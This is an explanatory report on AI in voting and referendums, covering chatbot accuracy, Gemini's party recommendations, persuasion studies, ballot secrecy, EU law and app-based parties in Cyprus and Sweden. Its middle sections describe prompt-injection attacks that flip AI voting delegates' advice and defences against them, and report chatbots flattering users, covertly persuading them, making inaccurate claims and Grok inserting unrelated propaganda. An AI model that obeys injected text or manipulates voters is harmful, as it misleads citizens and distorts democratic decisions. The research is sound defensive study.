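More than half of the summaries' roughly 940,000 citations were to just 78 web pages. Seven people read the most-cited pages and recorded whether each supported the initiative, opposed it or gave an overview. Which sources the summaries cited, and how often, varied by search engine and language. Hertweck concludes that the summaries are not neutral. The project did not grade the accuracy of the text, so this finding doesn't mean that the summaries were wrong.

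Search results already differed between languages before AI summaries. The Swiss think tank reatch found that Google's results on the 2023 climate law vote depended on the language and wording of the search. With a list of links, though, a voter can see that several sources exist and pick one, while a summary gives her a single text whose content has already been selected.

In Switzerland, which votes in four languages, the quality of a chatbot's answers may depend on the language of the question. ISD asked its ordinary questions in English and Spanish, about the same states and the same laws. The share of accurate and complete answers was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish, and every model did worse in Spanish. Even cautious researchers favour using these models for translation, but the results suggest that the citizens who need it may get the least reliable explanations. Answers in Romansh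 would probably be no better than those in Spanish, since far fewer people speak it.

AI summaries also make readers less likely to catch a mistake. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) describes a paper by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, which found that Google's AI Overviews reduce clicks to publishers' websites by 40%. Readers who do click may find that the cited source doesn't support the claim. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis that found this for about one in nine claims in the overviews. Lazar and Manuali are right that voters can consult another source, but fewer of them seem to do it.

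### Gemini's advice to German voters

A voter could also skip the explanations and ask a chatbot which party to support, and many chatbots will answer. When NPR pressed five of them before the midterms, four listed candidates to vote for. Atkinson and Saproza's study of Gemini also tested how good such advice would have been for people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election.

Atkinson and Saproza gave Gemini survey answers from 20 people at a time and had it recommend a party to each person. The respondents had rated their positions on three issues from 1 to 11 and the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. Atkinson and Saproza then used experts' estimates of the parties' positions to measure how far each voter was from the recommended party and from the party she had chosen, giving more weight to the issues she cared about.

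| If the voter had followed Gemini's advice | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Closer to her party than before | Just over 50% |
| Same party as before | Just over a third |
| Further from her party than before | Just over 12% |

The average gain was equivalent to moving about 1.5 points closer to the party on the 11-point scale, on an issue of the highest importance. It was 43% larger for the people least interested in politics than for the most interested, and 32% larger for those with the least formal education than for those with the most. Ordinary voting advice applications tend to miss these voters, because the applications' users are mostly young, educated and interested in politics. Chatbots might reach more of these voters, since people already have chatbots on their phones. In Pew's survey, however, 11% of adults under 50 had used a chatbot for election information, compared with 4%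 of older adults, so chatbot users also skew young.

Gemini's recommendations were also skewed. It recommended the AfD about 1.5 times as often as the weighted-distance formula did, but recommended Die Linke to fewer than 2% of voters, compared with 5% for the formula. It hardly ever recommended the BSW, a newer party that combines left-wing economic policies with opposition to immigration.

Most of the differences between Gemini and the formula were within the left or within the right. The formula would have matched most of the additional AfD voters with the conservative CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, and Gemini matched most of the missing Die Linke voters with the centre-left SPD. The difference still matters to a conservative who wants nothing to do with the AfD. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data, or that Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU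 as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, but neither they nor a voter could tell which explanation is right.

The gains should also be read with some caution. The measure covers only three issues, so someone who chose Die Linke because of high rents counts as badly matched if she disagrees with the party about immigration. Gemini also can't score higher than the formula, because the expert estimates of party positions that the formula uses also define the best match. Gemini fell short of that match for 32% of voters, and some of the shortfall may reflect reasonable disagreement about where the parties stand. The paper states that Gemini was given only voters' opinions and priorities, yet its description of the data files includes the party each person had voted for. If that column was in the files, it could have made the recommendations more similar to the actual votes.

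Nobody in the survey received the advice, so the study can't show how many would have followed it. A voter who followed it might choose a party closer to her views without learning any more about the parties.

### Learning more or only feeling informed

Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that reinforces the way a voter already leans, "so you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world." A man in West Virginia had noticed this tendency and called ChatGPT "a people pleaser".

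To separate learning from feeling informed, researchers have to assign people to a chatbot at random, then test what they know and ask how well informed they feel. In the invented results below, both chatbots make people feel better informed than the official guide does, but only chatbot A teaches them more.

| Source | Average score out of 10 | Share who feel well informed |
|---|---|---|
| Official guide | 5 | 50% |
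| Chatbot A | 7 | 70% |
| Chatbot B | 5 | 70% |

Researchers could not tell these chatbots apart with a satisfaction survey. They would also miss the opposite case, in which people learn something but don't feel better served. Agarwal and Sen found no measurable improvement in people's ratings of the quality of their searches when Google showed AI Overviews, but those ratings don't measure knowledge.

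In the BallotBot experiment, which tested knowledge, the chatbot's users did better on detailed questions than people with the official guide. This is encouraging because the guide is a demanding comparison, as many voters would otherwise have read nothing. The political scientist Yamil Velez similarly says in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people won't spend hours researching their options at the county clerk's office. A year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot, but he thinks the tools have become more accurate.

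Unlike BallotBot, the chatbots that most people use aren't restricted to the official guide. An experiment could give a third group an ordinary chatbot and test everyone on some questions that the chatbot tends to get wrong. If that group answered those questions wrong more often and with more certainty than people who had read nothing, the chatbot would have left them worse informed on those points, however much they had learned about the rest of the measure.

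## Who could manipulate an AI-assisted vote?

Most of the mistakes in chatbots' answers about elections were accidents, but some people will have reasons to cause mistakes on purpose. People who draft a proposal can word it to influence the models that read it, and participants in a consultation can do the same with their opinions. Campaigns can use chatbots to persuade voters. The companies or governments that run the models can change what the models tell everyone.

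### Proposals written for AI readers

In Free Systems, Andrew Hall describes testing how easily a proposal's author could mislead an AI delegate. He used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to write down his views on how companies should be run, such as his preference for transparency and his distrust of concentrated power. He then gave the delegate a shareholder proposal that asked Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate advised him to vote no, for the reasons he would have given. When Hall added a passage that only the AI would notice, with invented claims that large investors supported the proposal, the delegate advised him to vote yes.

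This is an example of prompt injection, in which someone places text in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. Hall, who is not a hacker, did it in about ten minutes. He writes that advanced models often detect hidden text and flag it as a problem, so his one success doesn't show how often such attacks would work. An election office could prevent hidden-text attacks by giving models only the text that voters can see.

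Visible text can mislead a model too. Hall built another adviser that imitated ISS, a firm that tells investors how to vote, and it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real proposals. Like ISS, it recommended voting against a proposal that Disney report on its diversity programmes. It recommended voting for the proposal after Hall added a section on how to evaluate it, in which he told the AI that major investors favoured such ideas. Most of his other changes to the framing had little effect on this adviser but often swayed a model without ISS's principles, so detailed instructions seem to offer some protection.

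Hall recommends that delegates focus on what a proposal requires and discount its claims about who supports it. Endorsements can still be a useful shortcut for voters, but a delegate should get them directly from the organisations.

Hall expects campaigns to exploit these weaknesses in public votes. In his scenario for 2028, California has twelve measures on the ballot, and 40% of voters use AI to help decide. The sponsors of a housing measure test its language on the leading models and keep the phrases that make the models describe it favourably. They also make the opposing arguments resemble those that models tend to dismiss as coming from special interests. Hall compares this to the way people write websites for search engines.

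Part of the scenario is unlikely, because opponents of a California measure write their own arguments for the official guide and could test them on the same models. The sponsors control the text of the law, but they have to finalize it before they collect signatures. People vote many months later, when they may be using newer models that respond differently to the same phrases. Sponsors could adapt their advertisements and websites much faster, so a chatbot that searches the web may be easier to influence than one that reads only the official text.

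### Participants who write instructions instead of opinions

Systems that combine citizens' opinions have to accept text from the public, so restricting access can't prevent prompt injection. In the third chapter of his thesis, Gudiño-Rosero tested how much damage one participant could do. He used opinions that UK residents, in groups of about five, had written in 2023 for the Habermas Machine experiments. For 62 policy questions, he replaced one opinion in each group with an attack and had seven small language models write consensus statements with and without it.

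Software classified each statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it, or ambiguous. Gudiño-Rosero counted an attack as successful if the classification changed, even in a direction the attacker didn't want. He compared 35,521 pairs of statements and included only those where the statement without an attack had matched the group's majority.

Attacks worked best when opinions were evenly balanced. Attacks in favour of a policy turned 79.2% of ambiguous statements into agreement, and 58% of those that had disagreed. Attacks against a policy turned 49.2% of ambiguous statements into disagreement, and 35.3% of those that had agreed. Direct commands and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals, false experts or invented statistics. The models therefore seem to have had more trouble telling opinions from instructions than resisting persuasion.

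On nearly all the models, attacks that favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than attacks that favoured left-wing parties seeking independence from the UK.

Gudiño-Rosero then added three defences, one after another, to a small model from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Defences in use | Statements whose position changed |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A reasoning model detects and deletes attacks | 47.7% |
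| The same, and software reduces each opinion to a position and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| The same, and training teaches the model to count the positions before it writes | 20.2% |

The detector caught more than 99% of the attacks and deleted no genuine opinions, yet almost half of the statements still changed. Most of those changes can't have come from the model following an attack, because the attack had been removed. A likelier cause is that the model was bad at working out the majority, which would explain why training it to count helped so much. Each attack also replaced a real opinion, so some of the undefended statements may have changed because that opinion was missing. The 57.9% therefore probably overstates the attacks' own effect.

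The full set of defences changed the position of about 15% of statements even when there was no attack. Gudiño-Rosero also warns that attackers can study any published detector until they find a way around it. He suggests writing statements for small groups first and merging them later, so that a successful attack starts with only one group. This could be important in a large consultation, where a model that follows one participant's instruction may ignore the opinions of thousands of others.

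### Fake participants and exaggerated opinions

Someone who can't control the model can still pretend to be many people. This was a problem before language models. The New York attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million public comments on a 2017 US proposal about internet regulation were fake. Many fake comments repeat the same sentences, which makes them easier to detect, but a language model can give each invented person a different story and style.

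The number of fake participants an attacker needs to block an agreement depends on how the system combines opinions, and a rule that protects minorities can lower that number. In the earlier Polis example, 42 people in a group of 70 and 18 in a group of 30 supported a statement. To deprive it of an overall majority, an attacker would need 20 fake opponents, making the result 60 out of 120. But if the organiser looks for statements with a majority in both groups, six would be enough, because support in the smaller group would fall to 18 out of 36. The six would have to vote like that group on other statements so that the software placed them in it.

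A slate of five statements for 100 people has a similar weakness. An attacker could claim one of the five by adding 25 fake participants who all expressed the same view, since they would make up a fifth of the new total of 125.

Real participants can also gain by exaggerating. Suppose a town asks five residents how much to spend on a playground, and their honest answers are 40,000, 50,000, 50,000, 60,000 and 70,000 francs. The average is 54,000. If the resident who wants 70,000 says 100,000 instead, the average rises to 60,000, closer to what she wants. The median, or middle answer, stays at 50,000 because her honest answer was already above it.

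No voting rule can remove this incentive in every situation. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when voters rank the options and three or more can win, any rule that always picks a single winner either makes one person a dictator or sometimes rewards a voter for ranking dishonestly. A yes-or-no majority vote avoids the problem, since a voter who supports a measure can't do better than voting yes. But voters can gain by being dishonest on a free-form ballot. If the model gives more weight to people who describe greater suffering, a shopkeeper who mildly dislikes a new bus lane has a reason to write that it will bankrupt her.

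Organisers can make fake participation much harder by checking identities or inviting a random sample of residents. Neither method stops participants from exaggerating their views, but for questions about amounts, using a fixed scale and taking the median answer would limit the effect of exaggeration.

### Campaigns with persuasive chatbots

A campaign could use a chatbot to persuade voters directly instead of misleading their own AIs. Two large studies from December 2025 measured how well chatbots persuade voters. In *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues reported experiments on national elections in three countries and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

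Among 2,306 Americans, talking with a chatbot raised support for the presidential candidate it promoted by about two to three points on a 100-point scale. That is more than the average political advertisement achieves (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). In studies of 1,530 people in Canada and 2,118 in Poland, the shift among opposition voters was about ten points (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

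The Massachusetts test had only 500 participants but produced the largest shift, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* puts it at roughly 10 to 14 points. The lack of party labels may make people easier to persuade about a ballot measure than about a presidential candidate. The points track support on a 100-point scale, however, and someone who moves from 20 to 32 will probably still vote no.

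The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. In it, 76,977 people in the UK talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. The average version of the chatbot moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points. The researchers estimated that a version with every feature chosen for persuasiveness would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

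A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained in the conversations Hackenburg and colleagues followed up, and about a third remained in Lin's experiments, according to Vargiu and Nai.

The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, and each additional factual claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. But the more persuasive versions were less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, the chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation, and fact-checking rated 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The false claims therefore seem to be a side effect of asking the models for so many facts, and a campaign could spread them without intending to lie.

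Tailoring arguments to each person added less than half a point on average. This weakens the fear that AI will persuade voters mainly by using their personal data. However, the studies did not test ads that a campaign shows only to selected people.

It is less clear whether AI persuasion favours the rich. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which describes four experiments with 6,923 people, raises the possibility that success at persuasion will depend on access to the most powerful systems. But Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by having another model select its most convincing replies. Many groups could afford to do that, including those that want to avoid the safeguards on commercial chatbots.

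Chatbots can also get people to act. In experiments with 14,779 UK adults, chatbot conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*). The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so a sponsor could use a chatbot to collect signatures for an initiative without changing anyone's mind.

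### Persuasion outside a survey

All these experiments paid people to take part in a conversation, whereas in real life people can close the window. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use a general-purpose chatbot built on commercially available models.

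After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided the participants. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end. The researchers then treated a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as a hypothetical ballot measure.

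| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for the measure | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change was too small to distinguish from chance. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and four in ten participants never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. When the subject came up, the chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

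The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two methods, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, and most of it might have faded within a month. Even so, a campaign's main difficulty is likely to be finding people who will talk to its chatbot, and those who choose to may already support the campaign.

### The companies and governments that run the models

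A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed quickly. A subtler change could go unnoticed for longer, but Velez and colleagues found that it would be ineffective if the subject rarely came up.

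Anthropic data cited by Velez and colleagues show that only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting. But a voter who asks a chatbot to explain a ballot measure gives it a chance to influence the vote, and an AI delegate would have that chance on every measure.

A smaller test by the same researchers is closer to this situation. They asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly gave some a favourable account of it and others a balanced one. The favourable account moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted explanation of a measure may therefore sway opinion much more than a slanted remark in a conversation about something else.

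The damage also depends on how many voters share a model. Suppose 10 million people vote and 4 million of them follow an AI's advice. Each model has a bias that switches the votes of 5% of its users, and the bias is equally likely to favour yes or no. If everyone uses the same model, it switches 200,000 votes in one direction. If people divide equally among several models with independent biases, some of the switches cancel out, and the typical net effect is:

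200,000 ÷ √(number of models)

| Number of models | Typical net switch | Results it could reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 votes | Closer than 52% to 48% |
| 4 | 100,000 votes | Closer than 51% to 49% |
| 100 | 20,000 votes | Closer than 50.2% to 49.8% |

Concentration also makes it easier for outsiders to manipulate a vote. According to Hall, ISS and one competitor control more than 90% of the market for advising shareholders on how to vote, and JPMorgan is reportedly replacing such advisers with its own AI system for $7 trillion of its clients' investments. He imagines a future in which three AI systems control 80% of shareholder votes, so that an activist would study three models instead of lobbying millions of shareholders.

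Gudiño-Rosero argues that real systems should use open-source models under state control, because a model's knowledge depends on training data that may be biased or out of date. State control would also reduce the influence of companies. But when citizens call a referendum to overturn a law, the government is usually on one side, and it should not also control the software that explains the law to voters. An independent electoral body would have less of a conflict of interest.

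### Competition, open models, audits and warnings

Competition helps if the models differ, but Buterin observed that many behave alike. Hall wants companies to offer models with a range of political outlooks, so that voters can choose one that reflects their values instead of relying on a single, supposedly neutral model. This would make it harder to mislead everyone in the same way, though voters might hear fewer arguments against their side.

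Companies that manipulate their users could also lose them to competitors. In the eight-week experiment, people who used the persuasive chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or continue using it. But these differences were small, and people didn't use the chatbot measurably less during the experiment. A company might accept losing some users to win one important vote.

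Outsiders can examine and test an open model, but a campaign can also use it to test thousands of drafts without a company noticing. Using an open model doesn't guarantee that a service is honest, because whoever operates the service can add hidden instructions.

Audits can detect some of those instructions. As Velez and colleagues point out, hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors can ask the same questions repeatedly and look for changes. If they record which side each answer favours, 400 answers are enough to estimate the share that favours yes to within about five percentage points. To get within one point, they need almost 10,000. Software makes samples of this size feasible. During the 2024 US election campaign, a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology collected more than 16 million answers from a dozen models (Kulp 2025, *MIT researchers studied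 16 million election-related AI responses*).

The answers in that study changed over time and varied with what users revealed about themselves, such as their party. Auditors therefore have to keep testing until the vote and pose as many kinds of user. A dishonest operator might still recognise the auditors' accounts and give them balanced answers. Volunteers could make this harder by sharing their real conversations with the auditors.

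Auditors also need someone to act on what they find. In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed that companies that steer chatbots towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be committing consumer fraud, according to *Trusting Chatbots with Our Ballots (At the Worst Possible Moment)*. The threat of penalties could deter secret manipulation. But enforcement would also give a government agency a say in which answers count as ideological, so the agency would need to be independent of the politicians whose measures are on the ballot.

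General warnings that a chatbot is biased can backfire. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that a chatbot trying to correct misconceptions about economics persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased. A campaign could therefore use such a warning to discredit a chatbot that was telling voters the truth.

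Hall proposes a more specific warning that would tell users when a small change in a proposal's wording reverses the AI's advice. A delegate could read a measure's official text and several paraphrases with the same legal effect. If it recommended yes for some versions and no for others, it would return the decision to the user. It could also compare its advice with and without the sponsors' statements about the measure's purpose and who supports it. This comparison would probably have caught the change in the Disney case.

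Such a test needs careful paraphrases, because replacing "may" with "must" can change a law. It would also miss any bias that stays the same whatever the wording. And it might produce many warnings. In the Chilean, French and Brazilian study, swapping two proposals changed models' choices 12% to 31% of the time. If rewording changed the advice as often, a voter would have to decide about two to four of California's fourteen measures for 2026 herself.

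## Would an AI-assisted vote be secret, lawful and accepted?

Even an AI delegate that nobody can mislead would hold a detailed record of its owner's politics. Election officials try to prevent such a record by noting who has voted but not how. An AI-assisted vote would have to preserve that secrecy, comply with voting law and satisfy citizens who distrust the software.

### Counting each person once

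Postal voting can use two envelopes. The voter seals her ballot in a blank inner envelope, puts it inside an outer one and signs the outer one. Officials check the signature, take out the inner envelope and mix it with the others before opening any.

Software can do something similar with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to prove a statement without revealing anything else. A voter can prove that her secret key belongs to somebody on the electoral register without revealing who. Her device also combines the key with the referendum's number to produce a code. The same key always gives the same code in that referendum, so a second ballot is easy to spot, but nobody can work out the key from the code.

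The proof doesn't show who is holding the phone. A man who knows his wife's password can vote once as himself and once as her. Officials also need an ordinary identity check when they issue the keys, because without one, someone who registers under two names will get two keys.

### Why a delegate makes votes easier to buy

Suppose someone offers €50 to anybody who votes no. With a secret ballot, a voter who supports the measure can take the money, vote yes and lie about it. The buyer knows this, so he has little reason to pay.

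An AI delegate could give a vote buyer the proof he now lacks of how someone voted. The avatar in Grandi's story keeps a list of its owner's past decisions, and a buyer could ask to see it. He could also pay people to install an agent he had set up to vote his way on every measure. An employer or a violent partner could make the same demands without paying.

Even if the list were deleted, anyone who copied the delegate's record could run the same model on it and see how the delegate votes. Preventing this conflicts with the demand that outsiders be able to reproduce a model's output, because a model that always gives the same answer from the same record would also give it to someone who stole the record.

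Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI), a cryptographic voting system, partly protects against vote buying. It lets voters secretly replace an earlier vote or the key they used to sign it, so a buyer who watches someone vote can't tell whether that vote will count. But the operator who counts the votes can read them, so secrecy depends on the operator's honesty. A buyer can also stop a voter from changing her vote or key by keeping her phone until the poll closes.

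*Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* promotes BeTrueCore, an unbuilt system that would combine MACI with zero-knowledge proofs and hide interim results until eight in the evening. People would cast every vote themselves, and AI agents would have read-only access. But the system would give more weight to people whose ethical judgements had scored well in the past. In a public referendum, this would violate the principle of one person, one vote, however well the encryption worked.

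Encryption also protects only the ballot. A delegate needs to read its owner's opinions to predict her vote, so they must be stored somewhere in readable form. Storing them on her device reduces the risk of a mass leak but not the risk from someone who lives with her. An agent that only advises is less of a threat to the secrecy of her vote. Its record may reveal a good deal about her politics, but it can't prove how she voted, because she may have ignored the advice.

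### Whether citizens may hand over their vote

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, requires elections to be "by universal and equal suffrage" and by secret ballot (quoted in *Areas of assessment*, an EODS text on election standards). The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the treaty, applies these protections to referendums as well. Its *General Comment 25 (57)* (1996) says that nobody may force voters to disclose how they voted or intend to vote, and that voters can't waive this protection.

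A government therefore could not make people describe their politics to an official delegate before they were allowed to vote. The law on voluntary use is less clear. People are free to tell a friend how they will vote, and telling a piece of software seems similar. But if voters cannot waive secrecy, accepting a company's terms of service would not release the state from its duty to protect it.

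The UN Human Rights Committee also says that voters should form their opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind", and that any help for blind, disabled or illiterate voters should be independent. Such a helper is the nearest existing equivalent of an AI delegate, but the helper marks the ballot as the voter instructs, whereas an unsupervised delegate may vote on a measure the voter has never heard of.

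The Covenant doesn't mention voting by proxy, and countries have different rules on it. The UK lets a voter appoint a proxy, who must also be eligible to vote. Swiss federal law allows proxy voting where the canton allows it in its own votes. But the criminal code makes it an offence to collect or fill in ballot papers systematically, and a company whose agents completed thousands of ballots would risk breaking that rule. California's constitution provides that "voting shall be secret".

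The lawmakers who wrote these rules had human proxies and helpers in mind. A state would probably have to change its law before software could cast a vote in an official referendum. The law already allows a voter to read an AI's recommendation and mark her own ballot.

### The EU's rules for systems that influence votes

The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk. These include systems meant to influence how people vote, or the result of a referendum or election, if people are directly exposed to the output. Providers may still sell high-risk systems, but must first assess and reduce the risks and make human oversight possible. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the classification to specific cases.

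| System | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot that promotes a policy | High-risk |
| AI that matches voters' views to parties | High-risk |
| Questionnaire with a fixed scoring formula | Not an AI system |
| Election authority's neutral information chatbot | Not high-risk |
| General chatbot that refuses to give voting advice | Not high-risk |
| Tool that drafts campaign texts for staff to review and deliver | Not high-risk |
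| Software that only scans and counts ballots | Not high-risk |

The high-risk rules would therefore probably not apply to Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which has a published scoring rule, but would apply to an LLM that gave the same kind of advice. One of Altman's main concerns would also fall outside those rules, because the Act exempts software that only helps campaigners write their messages.

It is less clear whether general chatbots that do give voting advice count as high-risk. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* says the draft implies that a chatbot without safeguards against giving such advice could be high-risk, but does not state it as a clear rule. This matters because many chatbots name candidates when users press them.

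AI delegates are not among the European Commission's examples. A delegate that recommends how to vote on a measure resembles the matching tools in the table, so it would probably be high-risk. Requiring a human to approve each vote would not be enough to exempt it. Nor could its provider use the exemption for minor or preparatory tasks, which excludes systems that profile people. Read literally, the rule could miss the least supervised delegates, those that vote without showing their owners anything, because the owners might not be "directly exposed" to the output. The Commission can still fix this in the final guidelines, which the European Partnership for Democracy expects by the end of 2026.

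The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them for this group of systems to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. So a company could launch a voting adviser in 2027 and run it through several later elections without meeting the high-risk requirements. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains.

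### Direct Democracy Cyprus

A political party can give citizens a say in binding decisions without changing the constitution if its elected members promise to vote as an app's users tell them. Direct Democracy Cyprus, founded by the YouTuber and member of the European Parliament Fidias Panayiotou, made this promise before the Cypriot parliamentary election of May 2026. It won 20,159 votes (5.42%) and 4 of the 56 seats.

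Citizens verify their identity in the party's app, Agorà, and indicate how they want its members to vote. Descriptions of the app don't mention AI. In March, more than 16,000 verified citizens used it to choose the party's candidates. That is large compared with the number of votes the party received, but only about 4% of the number of people who voted in the general election. Choosing candidates is also more exciting than voting on most bills, so turnout on ordinary legislation could be much lower.

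The party's members of parliament made their first important decision, the election of the president of parliament, without consulting the app. They supported the re-election of Annita Demetriou. *Έχει και η κοροϊδία τα όριά της* (Evripidou, 2026) reports that the party had not prepared Agorà for the vote despite its promise. *Φειδίας για τη στήριξη στην Αννίτα* (Afxentiou, 2026) reports Panayiotou's defence that the party's philosophy is not to throw eggs or stones at the wall as the opposition does. The members of parliament apologised on the party's podcast a few days after the vote. Two party members still published a video soon afterwards criticising the leadership for bypassing the app (Cyprus Mail, *Fidias supporters displeased as app bypassed for House president vote*, 2026).

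The episode shows how weak such a promise is. Users who felt betrayed could complain or vote for another party next time, but the parliamentary vote stood. The members' freedom to break the promise would be useful if someone took over the app with fake accounts, but they could reject an honest result just as easily.

Fake accounts are a serious danger because so few people may decide a law. Suppose 3,000 citizens vote in the app on a bill and the four members follow the majority. If the other 52 members split evenly, 1,501 people can decide the law for the whole country. An attacker would need far fewer false identities than in a national referendum.

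A party could also introduce AI delegates sooner than a state could. The app's users advise members of parliament and don't cast official ballots, so rules about who may fill in a ballot paper would not obviously apply. However, the UN Human Rights Committee asks states to ensure that parties respect the relevant voting rights in their internal affairs, and those rights could include secrecy.

### Demoex in Sweden

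Demoex, a local party in the Stockholm suburb of Vallentuna, tried the same approach more than twenty years earlier. Several students and their philosophy teacher founded the party in 2002 after a school discussion about why so few young people took part in politics. It won a seat on the municipal council that year with 1.7% of the vote. Its share rose to 2.9% in 2006 and fell to 1.76% in 2010.

Any resident over 16 could register on its website. Demoex dealt with the burden of reading by letting users choose the agenda:

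1. Users rated each item of council business from 1 to 5.
2. Items with an average above 3 went to an online debate.
3. Users voted up to a day before the council met, and the party's councillor had signed a contract to follow the result.

Users could also choose someone to advise them on a subject. An LLM could now summarise each item before users rated it, but the filter does not need AI. Users would have to recognise an important item from a short description, and could easily skip a dull clause with large consequences.

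If the party held several seats, its rule was to divide its councillors' votes in proportion to the users' votes. With five seats and 60% support for a proposal, three councillors would vote yes and two no. If the four Cypriot members followed this rule, 60% support would give 2.4 yes votes, which rounds to two for and two against. The minority's view would reach parliament, but the party's votes would cancel out. If all four voted with the majority instead, the app would have much more influence, but the 40% of users on the losing side would have none.

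### Who takes part and who is left out

Cypriots who have no smartphone, or who can't pass an online identity check, can't take part in Agorà. Membership fees could also exclude poorer supporters if the party ever limited app votes to paying members. In October it announced an annual fee of €60 to €70, compared with €20 at the country's two largest parties, according to Cyprus Mail's *Direct Democracy to charge €60-70 for membership, triple that of other parties* (2026).

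The UN Human Rights Committee regards property and literacy requirements for official votes as unreasonable, and says that voters should not have to belong to a party. It also asks states to help people overcome poverty, illiteracy and language barriers. AI could help with the last two by reading a measure aloud or translating it. But if the best AI delegates required a subscription, richer citizens would have their votes cast more accurately, even though everyone formally had one vote. A state that permitted AI delegates would therefore have a strong reason to provide a good one free, through a body independent of the government.

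Easier access doesn't guarantee that people come back, as Habermolt's builders found. Delegates that vote by default would raise reported turnout, but the figure would no longer show how many citizens cast their own votes. If 400 people in a town of 1,000 citizens voted themselves and delegates voted for another 400, reported turnout would be 80%, twice the share who cast their own votes.

| Votes | Yes | No | Share in favour |
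|---|---|---|---|
| Cast by citizens | 220 | 180 | 55% |
| Cast by delegates | 176 | 224 | 44% |
| Total | 396 | 404 | 49.5% |

The delegates' votes double turnout from 40% to 80% and defeat the measure, though the citizens they were cast for may never have seen them. The delegates might be right about what the absent citizens want. But the 220 people who voted yes would have an obvious complaint, and officials would have no separate count of human votes to help them answer it. Publishing separate totals for human and delegate votes would at least show when the delegates had decided the result.

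### The AI penalty

Some people may stay away from a process simply because it uses AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a test of this, run in February 2025 with 1,850 people from an online panel that matched the German population in age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, drawn at random from 12 involved in organising a public discussion, such as recruiting a balanced group, summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. Three of the six, also chosen at random, were described as done by an AI and the other three as done by humans. After each description, people rated their interest in taking part and answered five questions about the quality of the process, including whether they trusted it.

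| Rating | Average | Standard deviation | Change when an AI did the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in taking part | 3.95 | 1.98 | −0.30 |
| Quality of the process | 4.16 | 1.29 | −0.29 |

The drop in interest is about 15% of a standard deviation, and the drop in quality about 22%. Both effects are modest, but the sample was large enough to rule out chance. People were especially wary of AI that summarised contributions, organised arguments or combined opinions, the tasks that supporters of consensus statements most want to give it. They rated AI fact-checkers about as highly as human ones, although AI arguably checks facts less well. The comparison of individual tasks was exploratory, so it needs a second test.

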